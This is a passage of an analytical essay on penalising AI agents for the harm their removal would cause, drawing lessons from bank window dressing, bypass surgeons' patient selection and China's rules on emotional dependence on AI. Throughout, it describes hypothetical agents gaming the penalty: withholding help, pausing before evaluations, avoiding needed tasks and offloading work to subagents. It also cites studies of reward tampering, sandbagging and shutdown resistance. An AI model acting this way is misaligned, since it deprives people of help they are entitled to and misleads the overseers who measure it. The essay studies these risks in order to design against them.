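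SUERF's *Is window dressing by banks systemically important* summarizes a study that approximated EU banks' scores every quarter from supervisory data, to compare year-end scores with those from the rest of the year. Some banks shrank enough at year-end to reduce their extra capital requirements or stay off the list. They mainly cut derivatives and their lending to and borrowing from other financial firms. Banks with less capital to spare shrank more. A news report by Huw Jones quotes the study's estimate that, without window dressing, up to 13 EU banks would have faced closer supervision and higher requirements.

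A fall in December doesn't prove that a bank is dressing up its accounts. The ECB (2023), the euro area's central bank, notes that year-end data also reflect seasonal changes in demand, and customers may trade less around the holidays. But seasonal demand is a weak explanation for the whole fall, because it would have to drop most at the banks that gain most from a lower score.

Basel Committee researchers Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) tried to separate window dressing from seasonal effects in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*. They drew on a quantitative impact study, in which regulators collect data from banks to work out what a rule does or would do. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*, the Committee's research attributes around half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing. An S&P analyst quoted in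 Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* said the Committee now believed it could refute the seasonal explanation. The estimate of one half suggests a weaker conclusion, that seasonal and other causes explain some of the contractions but not all of them.

The trade associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA, which represent the firms that pay the charge, replied that the evidence for such behaviour was not robust. Their objection is stronger against any particular estimate of its size than against the finding that some banks time their activity. Separate teams reached that finding, and both European studies linked the timing to incentives.

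Customers and markets can suffer as well. According to the same analyst, one of the Committee's concerns is that trading dries up in some markets when banks pull back just before a reporting date. This is plausible because most banks' years end on 31 December, so a firm that loses one counterparty that week will find others pulling back too.

### The move to averaged data

In March 2024, the Basel Committee (2024) proposed that banks report averages over the year instead of year-end values. Its accompanying page, *Global systemically important banks* (2024), called window dressing "unacceptable" and warned that it could disrupt financial markets. The Committee considered averages of daily, month-end and quarterly figures, and saw benefits in making daily averaging the default, as quoted in The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB "Window Dressing"*. Of the three, only daily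 averaging removed the gain in the clinic example.

Daily figures are harder to produce for some indicators, and the Committee said it would consider evidence on specific ones. Regulation Tomorrow (2024) also discusses whether the new requirement should cover every bank in the assessment or a narrower group. The Committee leaned towards wide coverage because the scores are relative. When one bank window-dresses by reducing its activity for the reporting date, the others account for a larger share of the total and their scores rise, which puts banks that report honestly at a disadvantage.

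The trade-press article *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* suggests that averaging could calm the year-end market for repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds or other securities, but could also reduce how much business banks can take on. This resembles the clinic at β = 5, because a bank that can no longer avoid the charge by cutting back for a few days in December has a reason to do less all year.

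The reform has taken a long time. The Basel Committee still based its 2025 assessment on data from the end of the 2024 financial year. On 16 October 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to address window dressing and a broader consultation on the scoring method. Any effect on capital will come no earlier than January 2028, when the requirements in the list published that November begin to apply.

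### What carries over to AI agents

The banking evidence shows that a charge meant to make an institution less indispensable can lead it to look less indispensable just on the day it is assessed. Behn and colleagues found larger cuts where adjustment was easier, which suggests that this behavior is more likely when adjustment is easy. A software agent can adjust more easily than any bank, because a bank has to wind down contracts that other firms have signed, while the clinic's agent can stop answering referrals at midnight and start again a day later.

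But bankers read the rules, know the date and can calculate what a lower band is worth. An agent would have to learn these things in training or work them out, so designers cannot use the studies of banks to estimate how likely a trained system is to behave the same way. The studies do show that the opportunity is large enough that someone who understands it can use it.

Daily averaging is harder to apply to AI agents than to banks. A bank that knows its balance sheet every day can report a daily average, because its score comes from its accounts. W_off isn't recorded in any accounts, so the clinic would have to estimate every day how its staff would manage without the agent. The direct way to find out is a practice removal, which would be impractical to repeat daily. A random evaluation date is therefore more useful for AI agents, because it gives the same incentive with far fewer measurements.

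The bands and shared evaluation date in the banking rules are both worth avoiding. Suppose the clinic's designers charge 22.5 for any average gap between 40 and 50, and 17.5 for one between 30 and 40. An agent with a gap of 42 that stops for a month lowers its average to 38.5 and saves 5, whereas a charge of half the average gap would save it only 1.75. If a city evaluated every clinic's agent in the same week, and they all stopped working, patients would have nowhere else to go. Staggering the dates would at least keep the agents from all stopping at the same time.

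### Telling a dip from a handover

Sometimes the gap falls before an evaluation because the agent has really handed over some of its work, for example to new staff who started in October and finished training in late November. The clinic should welcome this handover, but on the evaluation date it can look worse than a dip.

| Removal gap (W_on − W_off) | November | December | January |
|---|---|---|---|
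| Temporary dip | 80 − 35 = 45 | 35 − 35 = 0 | 80 − 35 = 45 |
| Real handover | 80 − 35 = 45 | 76 − 50 = 26 | 76 − 50 = 26 |

Measuring how well the staff manage without the agent some time after the evaluation distinguishes the handover from the dip. In January, W_off is 50 after the handover and 35 after the dip. The gap alone can mislead. If it stays low because the agent never resumed full service, the agent is withholding its help and the staff are no better prepared than before. If it rises again, the cause may be innocent, such as the new staff leaving or forgetting what they learned. Measuring W_off in December as well would show whether the staff ever had the skill.

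A seasonal lull is another innocent explanation, and the clinic can test for it by changing the evaluation date. A company that runs the same agent in forty clinics could randomly assign half of them a December evaluation and half a June one. If W_on falls in each group only in the month when that group expects its evaluation, the season is not the cause. The comparison among banks used similar reasoning, since the holidays come at the same time for all banks, however much they stand to gain from a lower score.

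A fall in the gap that tracks the evaluation date does not prove that the agent is gaming the penalty. The penalty is meant to give the agent a reason to hand work over, and some agents may do so only when an evaluation is near. If staff at the June clinics can still do the work alone in September, it makes little difference to them that the agent trained them with the June evaluation in mind.

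## Avoiding the tasks people need most

A penalty on the removal gap can also change which work an agent takes on. The agent may do its chosen work as well as it can while more important work goes undone. Suppose the clinic's agent has time for only one of two jobs. Setting medicine doses earns it a task reward of 10 and creates a removal gap of 45, while writing newsletters for patients earns 4 and creates a gap of 2.

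| Penalty weight (β) | Setting doses (10 − 45β) | Writing newsletters (4 − 2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | −12.5 | 3 |

The two scores are equal when β is 6/43, or about 0.14. Above that weight, the agent prefers newsletters. A designer who tested the agent on dosing alone could miss this change. At β = 0.2, setting doses still scores 1, more than doing nothing scores, so the agent would set doses in the test but write newsletters at the clinic.

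The agent turns down the more needed job whenever the extra penalty is greater than the extra reward. This happens easily if rewards vary less than needs do. In this example, the agent earns 2 points of reward per point of gap for newsletters and about 0.22 for doses. Such figures could result from basing rewards on users' ratings on a five-point scale, because users may rate a pleasant newsletter as highly as a dose that kept somebody out of hospital. If rewards rose in proportion to what each job adds to people's welfare, and the gaps consisted entirely of benefit, the agent would choose dosing at any penalty weight low enough for the agent to work at all.

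A penalty on lasting harm distorts the choice less. Suppose that, as under full service earlier, 30 of the 45 points are benefit and 15 are harm. Dosing then scores 10 − 15β against 4 for newsletters, so the agent switches to newsletters only when β exceeds 0.4. If the agent also trains the staff, dosing remains the better choice at every value of β unless the training reduces its reward by more than 6 points.

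An agent that avoids a task may look prudent. If the clinic's agent refers every question about doses to a doctor, an inspector will probably approve. The problem becomes visible only when the doctor has no time to answer.

### Why the gap is often largest where need is greatest

The removal gap for a task depends on how much the result matters and on how much worse people would do the task without the agent:

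removal gap = importance of the task × (quality with the agent − quality of the best substitute)

Suppose the same dosing agent could work in a city hospital with three pharmacists or in a village clinic with none. It would earn a reward of 10 in either place. The removal cost would be 5 at the hospital, where the pharmacists would take over, and 45 at the clinic. Neither place has lost any skills, so these figures also equal the benefit the agent brings. Because the rewards are equal, the agent prefers the hospital at any positive β, unless the designers give the clinic's work a lower penalty weight. Choosing the hospital means patients lose 40 points of benefit.

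People tend to be most in need where nobody else is available to help, so a penalty on the gap left by removing an agent will often be heaviest there. But the size of the gap doesn't always match the need. A hospital with two good backup generators needs electricity badly but loses little if one generator fails. The gap can also grow large for a moderately important task if everybody who knew how to do it has left.

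An AI agent could stay out of life-and-death work, where losing it would hurt most. That is reasonable in the city hospital, where the pharmacists can do the job and would get out of practice if the agent did it. In the village, an agent that stays away does the same harm as removing it would, starting on the first day, because patients never get the better care it could provide.

### Heart surgeons and published death rates

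Surgeons have been judged by a score they could improve by choosing their patients. New York began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries of the heart, for hospitals in December 1990 and for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients had been. But surgeons can see things about a patient that no database captures, so they could still lower their published rates by declining patients who were sicker than they looked on paper.

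In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested whether this happened, using records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. The records covered about 1.77 million heart attack patients and 970,000 bypass patients. They compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere over the same years, and measured how ill patients were by what hospitals spent on them in the year before admission.

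The study used heart attack patients as a comparison group. Bypass surgery is usually planned, so a surgeon can turn a patient away, but an ambulance takes a heart attack patient to whichever hospital is near. If the group of patients getting bypass surgery in the two states became healthier and the group of heart attack patients did not, surgeons were probably choosing healthier patients.

| Change in average prior-year hospital spending, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Three neighbouring states |
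|---|---|---|---|
| All heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |
| All bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |
| Heart attack patients who had a bypass | −8.8% | +3.1% | −2.7% |

The records show this, and surgeons had also admitted it. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the published rates had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

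Turning sick patients away accounted for less of the selection than the survey suggests. In the main analysis, the share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1 percent, and all of the extra operations went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients had bypasses about as often as before. They had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery with a balloon, although angioplasty deaths were not counted in the published bypass rates. When the researchers used only the neighbouring states for comparison, bypasses among sicker patients also fell, by about one percentage point.

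Healthier patients gained little from the extra surgery. Among sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4 percent, and repeat heart attacks rose by nearly half a point from 5.5 percent. One version of the analysis also found that the death rate within a year rose by 0.82 points, but the other found no significant change. The published rates also had a benefit, because more of the severely ill went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the policy did harm overall in its first years.

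Missed operations alone can't easily explain the harm to sicker patients. Angioplasties in this group fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points, which is less than the rise in heart failure readmissions. Even if every missed angioplasty had led to a readmission, part of the rise would be unexplained. Dranove and colleagues point to delays in treatment and to other changes in practice that they could not observe. Something else may also have gone wrong in those two states at the same time. The results held up in a check for earlier trends, but two states is a small sample.

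Other researchers had considered the same policy a success. Studies of New York in 1994 and 1998 found that deaths after bypass surgery fell sharply once the state published the rates. Dranove and colleagues reproduced that result by looking only at people who had the operation, whose one-year death rate fell by about one percentage point. They attribute this to surgeons operating on healthier people. The earlier studies couldn't rule this out because they left out patients who didn't have surgery.

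Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) objects that publication changes where patients go as well as whom surgeons accept, which makes the two effects hard to separate. This is less of a problem for the statewide figures than for a single hospital's, because the statewide figures count patients by where they live and would not change if patients switched hospitals. The same article reports that a newer study, by Chen and Meinecke, also found that publication led providers to select patients, and that it improved quality as well. The evidence for selection is therefore stronger than the evidence that publication did harm overall. Dranove and colleagues limited their conclusion of harm to the short run, since surgeons might later invest in their skills.

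The surgeons' score measured deaths and did not penalize them for being hard to replace. The comparison is still relevant because surgeons who could choose their cases responded to the score by changing which patients they accepted. A penalty on the removal gap gives an agent a stronger incentive to select its tasks this way. New York and Pennsylvania tried to adjust for difficult cases and fell short, whereas the penalty makes no such adjustment and is designed to rise with need. Dranove and colleagues suggested scoring hospitals on everyone who has an illness, not only those who get an operation, so that declining a patient would no longer improve the score.

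### China's rules on emotional dependence

China now has a rule against fostering dependence on AI, though it concerns emotional dependence. Five government agencies issued the rule in April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, described its aim as curbing emotional dependency on companion bots.

The interim measures on anthropomorphic AI interactive services apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to offer the public continuing emotional interaction, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. The measures exempt customer service, work assistants and teaching tools as long as they don't involve such interaction.

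Providers must not pander to users to the point of causing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships, and must not make dependence or the replacement of social life a goal. They must remind users every two hours how long they have been talking, and show a more prominent notice to users who seem to be growing dependent. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not try to keep them talking. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. A provider must submit a safety assessment when it launches a service or once the service has a million registered users. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan, even when someone's life or health has been harmed, but regulators can also order a provider to stop the service.

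These rules still allow adults to have AI companions. They even encourage companionship for the elderly and care for children, where human help can be scarce.

In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would withdraw custom agents from Doubao and Qwen, two of the country's largest chatbots. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that Doubao's agent feature would go offline on 15 July. Alibaba set 10 July for Qwen's humanlike and user-created agents and 15 July for its other agent functions. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* adds that Tencent had made the same move with Yuanbao in June. The general chatbots remained available, but users lost the named characters with a fixed manner that they could choose or build, including tutors and assistants as well as companions.

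ByteDance's and Alibaba's reasons for shutting down their personalized AI agents are only partly documented. Doubao's notice cited "product function adjustments", and Chen says only that the timing coincides with the rules. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* describes the companies as preparing for the regulations. An analyst quoted by Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, thought compliance was one motive and the companies also wanted to spend less on features with little commercial future.

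Compliance is very likely part of the explanation. Three competitors acted within weeks of one another, and the phrase "humanlike interactive agents" in Qwen's notice is close to the wording of the rules. But the companies withdrew more than the rules forbid, since a custom tutor that only teaches is exempt. Perhaps they found it cheaper to close the whole feature than to monitor millions of user-made characters for signs of emotional attachment, though nothing in the reported notices confirms this.

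If it is right, the companies responded to a rule against fostering dependence by dropping an activity they could have carried out differently. The clinic's agent does something similar when it could train the staff but gives up dosing instead. The comparison is loose, because the Chinese rules don't penalize providers in proportion to what users would lose. Nor has anyone shown that the withdrawn agents were the ones people needed most. Some users protested that they had long-standing companions, which suggests they were attached to them but doesn't show whether they were better off with them.

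### Moving the dependence elsewhere

Doubao's notice also directed users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times. Users who switch may become just as attached to a character there. Regulators can still act, because the rules apply to any service of this kind. A penalty attached to one agent doesn't cover other systems, so the agent can avoid it by getting another system to do the work.

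Suppose the clinic's agent sets up a second program to calculate doses and receives its reward of 10 because the doses are correct. If the clinic removes the agent, the program keeps running and the clinic loses nothing.

| What the agent does | Gap if the clinic removes only the agent | Gap if it removes the program too | Agent's score at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets doses itself | 45 | 45 | −12.5 |
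| Writes newsletters | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Has a second program set doses | 0 | 45 | 10 |

The agent now gets the full reward at any weight, even though the clinic depends on AI as much as if the agent had set the doses itself. A penalty on lasting harm also fails to penalize this dependence, because with the program running, welfare after the agent's removal is still 80, compared with 50 in a clinic that never had an agent. Penalizing the lasting trace would count that difference of 30 and lower the score to −5, but it would penalize the agent just as much for leaving behind a good manual.

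In 2020, Stuart Armstrong described a similar loophole in earlier impact penalties. Naiff and Goel summarize his argument, which concerns measures they call indexical because they refer to what the agent itself can do. Attainable utility preservation is one example. Suppose such a measure penalizes an agent for gaining power. The agent can build a subagent, another system that acts on its behalf, and let the subagent gain the power. The agent's own abilities don't change, so the penalty is small.

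A helpful subagent does not let the agent avoid a penalty for losing abilities, such as the one in relative reachability, because the agent would still have lost them. Naiff and Goel add that under such a measure, a sufficiently powerful agent can still do a great deal of damage while keeping all its options open.

Armstrong's argument holds only if the agent doesn't control the subagent once the subagent starts to act, since otherwise the subagent's actions count as the agent's own. Creating the subagent must also not bring a large penalty, which limits what the agent can build. Naiff and Goel report that these limits are loose. They also regard subagents as one symptom of a wider problem, because an agent could get the same result by persuading a person to act for it.

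This objection also applies to the removal gap, even though the gap measures people's welfare. W_off is defined by the removal of one named agent, so the penalty doesn't cover anything that survives the removal. The condition about control is even easier to meet here. The clinic's agent could keep adjusting the dosing program every day, and its penalty would stay at zero as long as the program could work without those adjustments. The agent could also recommend another company's product for the clinic to buy, instead of building one itself.

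A good handover can look the same. A clinic that moves its dosing to an independent, well-tested program has a real alternative to the agent, and the agent deserves credit for arranging it. The difference appears when people have a reason to remove the agent, such as learning that the model it runs on is leaking patient records. They can shut the agent down and keep the dosing program if it comes from another supplier and uses different software. But if the program runs on the same model, they have to give up both and lose 45 points, even though the agent's measured removal gap had been zero for a year.

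## Whether trained systems would respond this way

The calculations so far show which behaviour scores highest under a penalty on removal cost. A trained system would behave that way only if four conditions hold. Training must make the system's behaviour follow the penalty. The system must predict what lowers the penalty or discover it by trial and error. There must be a way to lower the measured removal cost without helping people. That way must also be easier than a real handover, since otherwise the system would hand over its work, as its designers hoped.

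The evidence is indirect. The closest evidence comes from the gridworld agents that put the vase back, but they were penalized for changing a tiny world, not for what people would lose by removing them. A direct test would be to train two copies of an agent on the same work, one with the penalty and one without, and compare how well people do while they have each copy and after it is removed.

### Reward as a goal, or as a way of shaping habits

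Alexander Turner, who proposed attainable utility preservation, later decided he had misunderstood what rewards do. Writing as TurnTrout, he argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a reward is just a number the training algorithm uses to adjust a system, so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely in similar situations.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of spotting trash, picking it up and carrying it to the can. The robot may later work out that the button changes its habits, but its training has given it no reason to press the button. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success without producing animals that mainly pursue it.

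Textbook theorems guarantee that some learners end up with the highest-scoring policy, but only if they explore enough. Turner points out that a real system that tried every action would soon destroy itself. An agent in a small gridworld can try nearly everything over 10,000 episodes, so its behavior is a poor guide to what a hospital's agent would learn.

Turner has since added a warning to his original post on attainable utility preservation, saying that the post wrongly treats reward functions as goals. If he is right, subtracting the removal cost from an agent's reward doesn't make the agent want to be easy to remove, and nobody can predict its plans from the formula alone.

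The objection is persuasive about motives, but an agent can learn to withhold help without any motive to evade the penalty. Suppose the clinic's agent is sometimes slow with referrals, for no particular reason. In slow weeks the removal gap is smaller, and the agent scores higher whenever the penalty falls by more than the task reward does. Training then makes slowness more likely, even if the agent doesn't know the penalty exists.

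Turner's later clarification supports this reply by separating two behaviours that people call reward hacking. In reward optimization, a system tries to raise its reward as an end in itself, for example by overwriting the program that computes it. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as copying the expected answers into a program instead of writing code that works. Turner thinks leading language models often do this, and withholding help would also count as specification gaming. His example for reward optimization is an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers gradually nudged Claude towards altering its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

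Turner has also given up one of his arguments from 2022, that a system early in training could not pursue reward because it would not yet have learned what reward was. Language models have already learned about reward from text before this kind of training begins, so training could strengthen any tendency to seek it. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

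*Reward is the optimization target* argues, against Turner, that people also select among training methods and finished systems. One participant in the discussion doubted that this pressure is strong enough to produce systems that care about reward. It wouldn't have to be that strong to cause a problem with removal cost, because a company that tests five versions of an agent and releases the one with the lowest removal cost may be choosing the least helpful version, whatever any of them cares about.

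The effect of training therefore depends largely on what accompanies a low penalty. If the gap falls only when the clinic's staff learn something, training strengthens teaching, but if it also falls when the agent is slow, training can strengthen slowness too.

### What an agent could work out

An agent can discover slow service by chance. It is much less likely to discover the strategy of stopping every December by chance, because it would have to stop in the right month and its training would have to include the yearly evaluation. If training doesn't include that evaluation, the agent has to know about it and plan for it.

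Language models can do some of the necessary reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", where a model reasons in writing about how somebody will grade or reward it. Turner cautions that such remarks are ambiguous. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may just mean doing well, may be repeating what it has read about AI, or may want the reward, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. For the clinic, the motive matters less than whether the model knows the date and acts on it.

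Language models can also deliberately underperform, and have done so in some tests. OpenAI warns that observing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and advises reading the results alongside its findings on whether the model recognizes when it is being tested.

### Measures that fall without helping anyone

The least doubtful of the four premises is that an agent can lower the removal gap without helping people, because this follows from the definition. Designers would also have to use proxies, which give the agent more ways to do this.

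*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains why reliance on language models is hard to measure. Older experiments gave people a recommendation and recorded whether they accepted it. A long conversation has no single moment of acceptance, and a user may keep one sentence of a reply and reject the next. Personal advice may also have no correct answer to check against. Among other measures, the paper suggests comparing a user's drafts with the final text to see how much of the model's output remains.

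Ibrahim and colleagues propose that researchers measure reliance on a model by how much users rewrite its text, which could work well in research. As a training penalty, this measure would be easy to game, because a model could appear to foster less reliance by writing clumsier sentences that users had to rewrite. But Ibrahim and colleagues also count underreliance as a failure and want researchers to check whether people achieve their goals, if necessary weeks later, and clumsy writing would do badly on that check.

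### Whether a handover is harder to learn

In several of the clinic examples, training the staff scored higher than any way of withholding help. But an agent doesn't always learn the highest-scoring behaviour first. Simple policy-gradient methods adjust an agent directly towards actions that turn out better than average. How strongly they push it towards a behaviour at first depends on how often the agent tries that behaviour and how far the behaviour's score exceeds the average.

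Suppose the clinic's agent earns 0.6 points of task reward for each point of welfare, and β is 0.5. With the earlier figures, full service scores 25.5, half service 27.5 and training the staff 32.6. Half service beats full service even though β is below 0.6, because staff who do half the work keep some of their skills, which raises W_off by 7 points. W_on falls by 15, so the gap narrows by 22. The agent starts out giving full service almost every time, so its average score is about 25.5. It gives half service on 5 percent of its attempts and completes the staff training on only 0.1 percent, because the training takes weeks of coordinated work.

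push towards half service ≈ 0.05 × 2 = 0.1

push towards training the staff ≈ 0.001 × 7.1 = 0.007

The push towards half service is about fourteen times as strong as the push towards training the staff, although training the staff would score more. Further learning might correct this, but the agent may rarely try a handover once it regularly chooses half service.

How far this applies depends on the kind of handover. A language model that has read thousands of manuals can write another one on request, perhaps as easily as it can slow down. Getting nurses to practise a procedure until they can do it alone depends on the nurses, and the benefit shows up much later. Designers could narrow the difference by first training the agent on demonstrations of good handovers, so that it attempts them often from the start.

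### What arguments for shutdown resistance assume

The usual argument that AI agents would resist shutdown also relies on inferring what an agent will do from what would serve it. Thorstad identifies extra assumptions in several versions of this argument, some of which matter here.

Whether a trained agent would resist being switched off or withhold its service depends partly on its other goals. Staying switched on helps with many goals, but an agent may also value people's welfare or respect for their wishes, so predicting either behavior requires knowing how the agent weighs these against one another. Suppose an agent values each point of W_on at w, in addition to the task reward r that it earns for that point. If W_off stays the same, the agent gains from holding back only when β exceeds r + w. With β at 0.5 and no task reward after delivery, an agent with a w of 0.6 would keep up its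 service. This protection applies to an agent that weighs consequences, and is less relevant to a habit that training has reinforced.

Another assumption concerns how a system behaves in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar proved in 2023 that shutdown avoidance is likely in certain settings, assuming that a system is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible. A person who has learned not to steal knows not to take an unattended albino snake, even if they have never come across one, and he cites evidence that language models also apply lessons to unfamiliar cases. An agent trained to keep its removal cost low could carry over both desirable and undesirable habits. If it has learned to prepare a clinic's staff, it will probably do the same in a law firm, but if it has learned to be slow, it may be slow there too.

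The experimental case that trained systems resist shutdown rests heavily on a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling the models to comply cut the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that a single study of a harmless task is weak evidence about catastrophes.

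Clear instructions might also prevent withholding, but people would find it harder to check that they had worked. An operator can more easily see that a model is still running after a shutdown command than that it gave only 80 percent of the help it could have given.

Arguments for catastrophic shutdown resistance also have to show that an agent would defy people even when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. A removal penalty can backfire without any such defiance, since an agent that withholds help may obey every command. Thorstad's criticisms also don't address the original reason for the penalty, which is that people may not want to give the shutdown command.

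He does raise a difficulty for the remedy. Some methods of preventing shutdown resistance impose a loss of performance, which he calls a safety tax. His example is a method by Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to be neutral between longer and shorter runs. In a small grid, an agent can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five and collect more coins. The trained agent still chooses the short run about half the time, however many coins the longer one offers. Benefits lost to a gap penalty are also a safety tax. Whether people should accept that loss depends on how often they would otherwise keep a dangerous agent because they depended on it, and nobody has good figures for that.

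### What OpenAI does about user reliance

OpenAI's published work on user reliance has focused on emotional attachment, as have China's rules. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 edition of the Spec, it promises ChatGPT's users transparency about the important rules.

According to *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI wants ChatGPT's default personality to be warm and helpful without seeking an emotional bond. The company avoids giving the assistant an invented life story, romantic interests or a fear of death, because these would invite unhealthy dependence. It also wants to explain the assistant's limits without making the assistant seem cold.

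OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, the company trained the updated model to discourage exclusive attachment, and clinicians helped define when attachment is unhealthy. The test, described in OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card*, uses language models to judge whether a reply breaks the company's policies on unhealthy dependence. The Decoder reports that compliance in this area rose from 50 to 97 percent with the update.

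That is a large improvement by the company's own measure, but the test counts only replies that break the rules. A model that answered every lonely user with one curt sentence could pass, so the result does not show whether the model became colder or less useful. The test also does not measure how well users would manage without ChatGPT.

OpenAI looks for one kind of over-correction, which is refusing harmless requests. In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, it claims that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. If so, more safety need not mean more needless refusals. But the claim covers requests in general, and a model could answer every question and still be cold to a user who has come to depend on it.

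### Reliance in real conversations

The largest body of evidence on how people depend on an assistant comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgments, or taking over decisions that should reflect their own values. They treated reliance separately, as a condition that might make such harm more likely. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe. When checked against human ratings, more than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level. The researchers grouped summaries of the conversations to study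 patterns without reading people's chats.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations (about one in 1,300). A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up around 40 percent of use.

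Disempowerment potential was more common where users relied more heavily on the assistant. In severe cases, people consulted Claude before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. Some worried about message limits or losing a conversation, which is the study's closest evidence of a removal gap. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed. But the study examined single conversations and did not follow people who lost access or compare them with people who had never used Claude, so its data cannot be used to estimate W_off or W_never.

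The study also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users had followed Claude's advice against their own values, often regretting it. A designer who used such ratings as the task reward could therefore be rewarding some of the dependence that a removal penalty is meant to discourage.

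But companies don't have to train on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a system that scores replies during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. Selecting replies this way did not much change the share that were disempowering, though the prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy.

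## Designs that reduce these incentives

Designers may not be able to predict how a trained agent would respond to a penalty on removal cost, but they can look for a design that doesn't reward offsetting or self-sabotage. Some designs change the penalty, some require that shutdown do no harm, and others make the agent indifferent to whether people shut it down.

### Charging for harm, or rewarding people's ability to cope

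A penalty on lasting harm leaves out W_on, so an agent can't lower the penalty just by serving people less well or by stopping work for an evaluation. Holding back lowers it only if doing so keeps people in practice. At the clinic, half service reduced the harm from 15 to 8 and W_on from 80 to 65, so if the agent couldn't train the staff, it would prefer half service only at a β above about 2.1. The main weakness is that this penalty can allow fragile work, because the agent gets no credit for leaving people better off than if they had never had it.

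Krakovna and colleagues proposed a reward in 2020 that could help designers estimate lasting harm without a full measure of welfare. It draws a random task that somebody might want done later and checks how quickly the agent could complete it from the present state. A reference agent tries the same task from the state that would exist if the first agent had done nothing. In a world without chance events, the credit is the smaller of the two results, so the agent gains nothing by beating the reference. Designers could put the clinic's staff in place of both agents and compare how well they handle a sample of jobs, such as rebooking a cancelled appointment, with and without a history of using the agent. The shortfall would then be a version of lasting harm, which has the same form:

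lasting harm = W_never − min(W_off, W_never)

Designers who want durable work can reward W_off directly:

score = r × W_on + β × W_off

Unlike the gap penalty, this design never subtracts anything for a higher W_on. With r at 1 and β at 0.5, training the staff scores 101, full service at the clinic 97.5, half service 86 and idling 75. Training scores highest whenever β is above 4/15 (about 0.27). No weight makes idling the best choice, because training gives the same W_off as idling and a higher W_on. The agent also has a reason to document its scheduling method, because doing so raises W_off from 50 to 75.

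The right weight, β, again depends on p, the chance that people will lose the agent. The score is proportional to expected welfare when β = p ÷ (1 − p), which is about 0.05 for a 5 percent chance and 1 for an even chance. If β were much larger, the agent would teach people how to file tax returns when they only want their returns filed.

This reward needs safeguards. If the agent earned credit whenever W_off rose and lost nothing when it fell, it could earn credit by letting the staff forget their work and then retraining them. W_off also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. An agent rewarded for it might discourage an experienced nurse from taking a job elsewhere, the same kind of interference that the starting-state baseline caused. Secretly causing breakdowns so that the staff keep a backup would also still earn the agent more than training them if more than two of the six points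 lost to the breakdowns went uncounted in the task reward.

### Charging each action once

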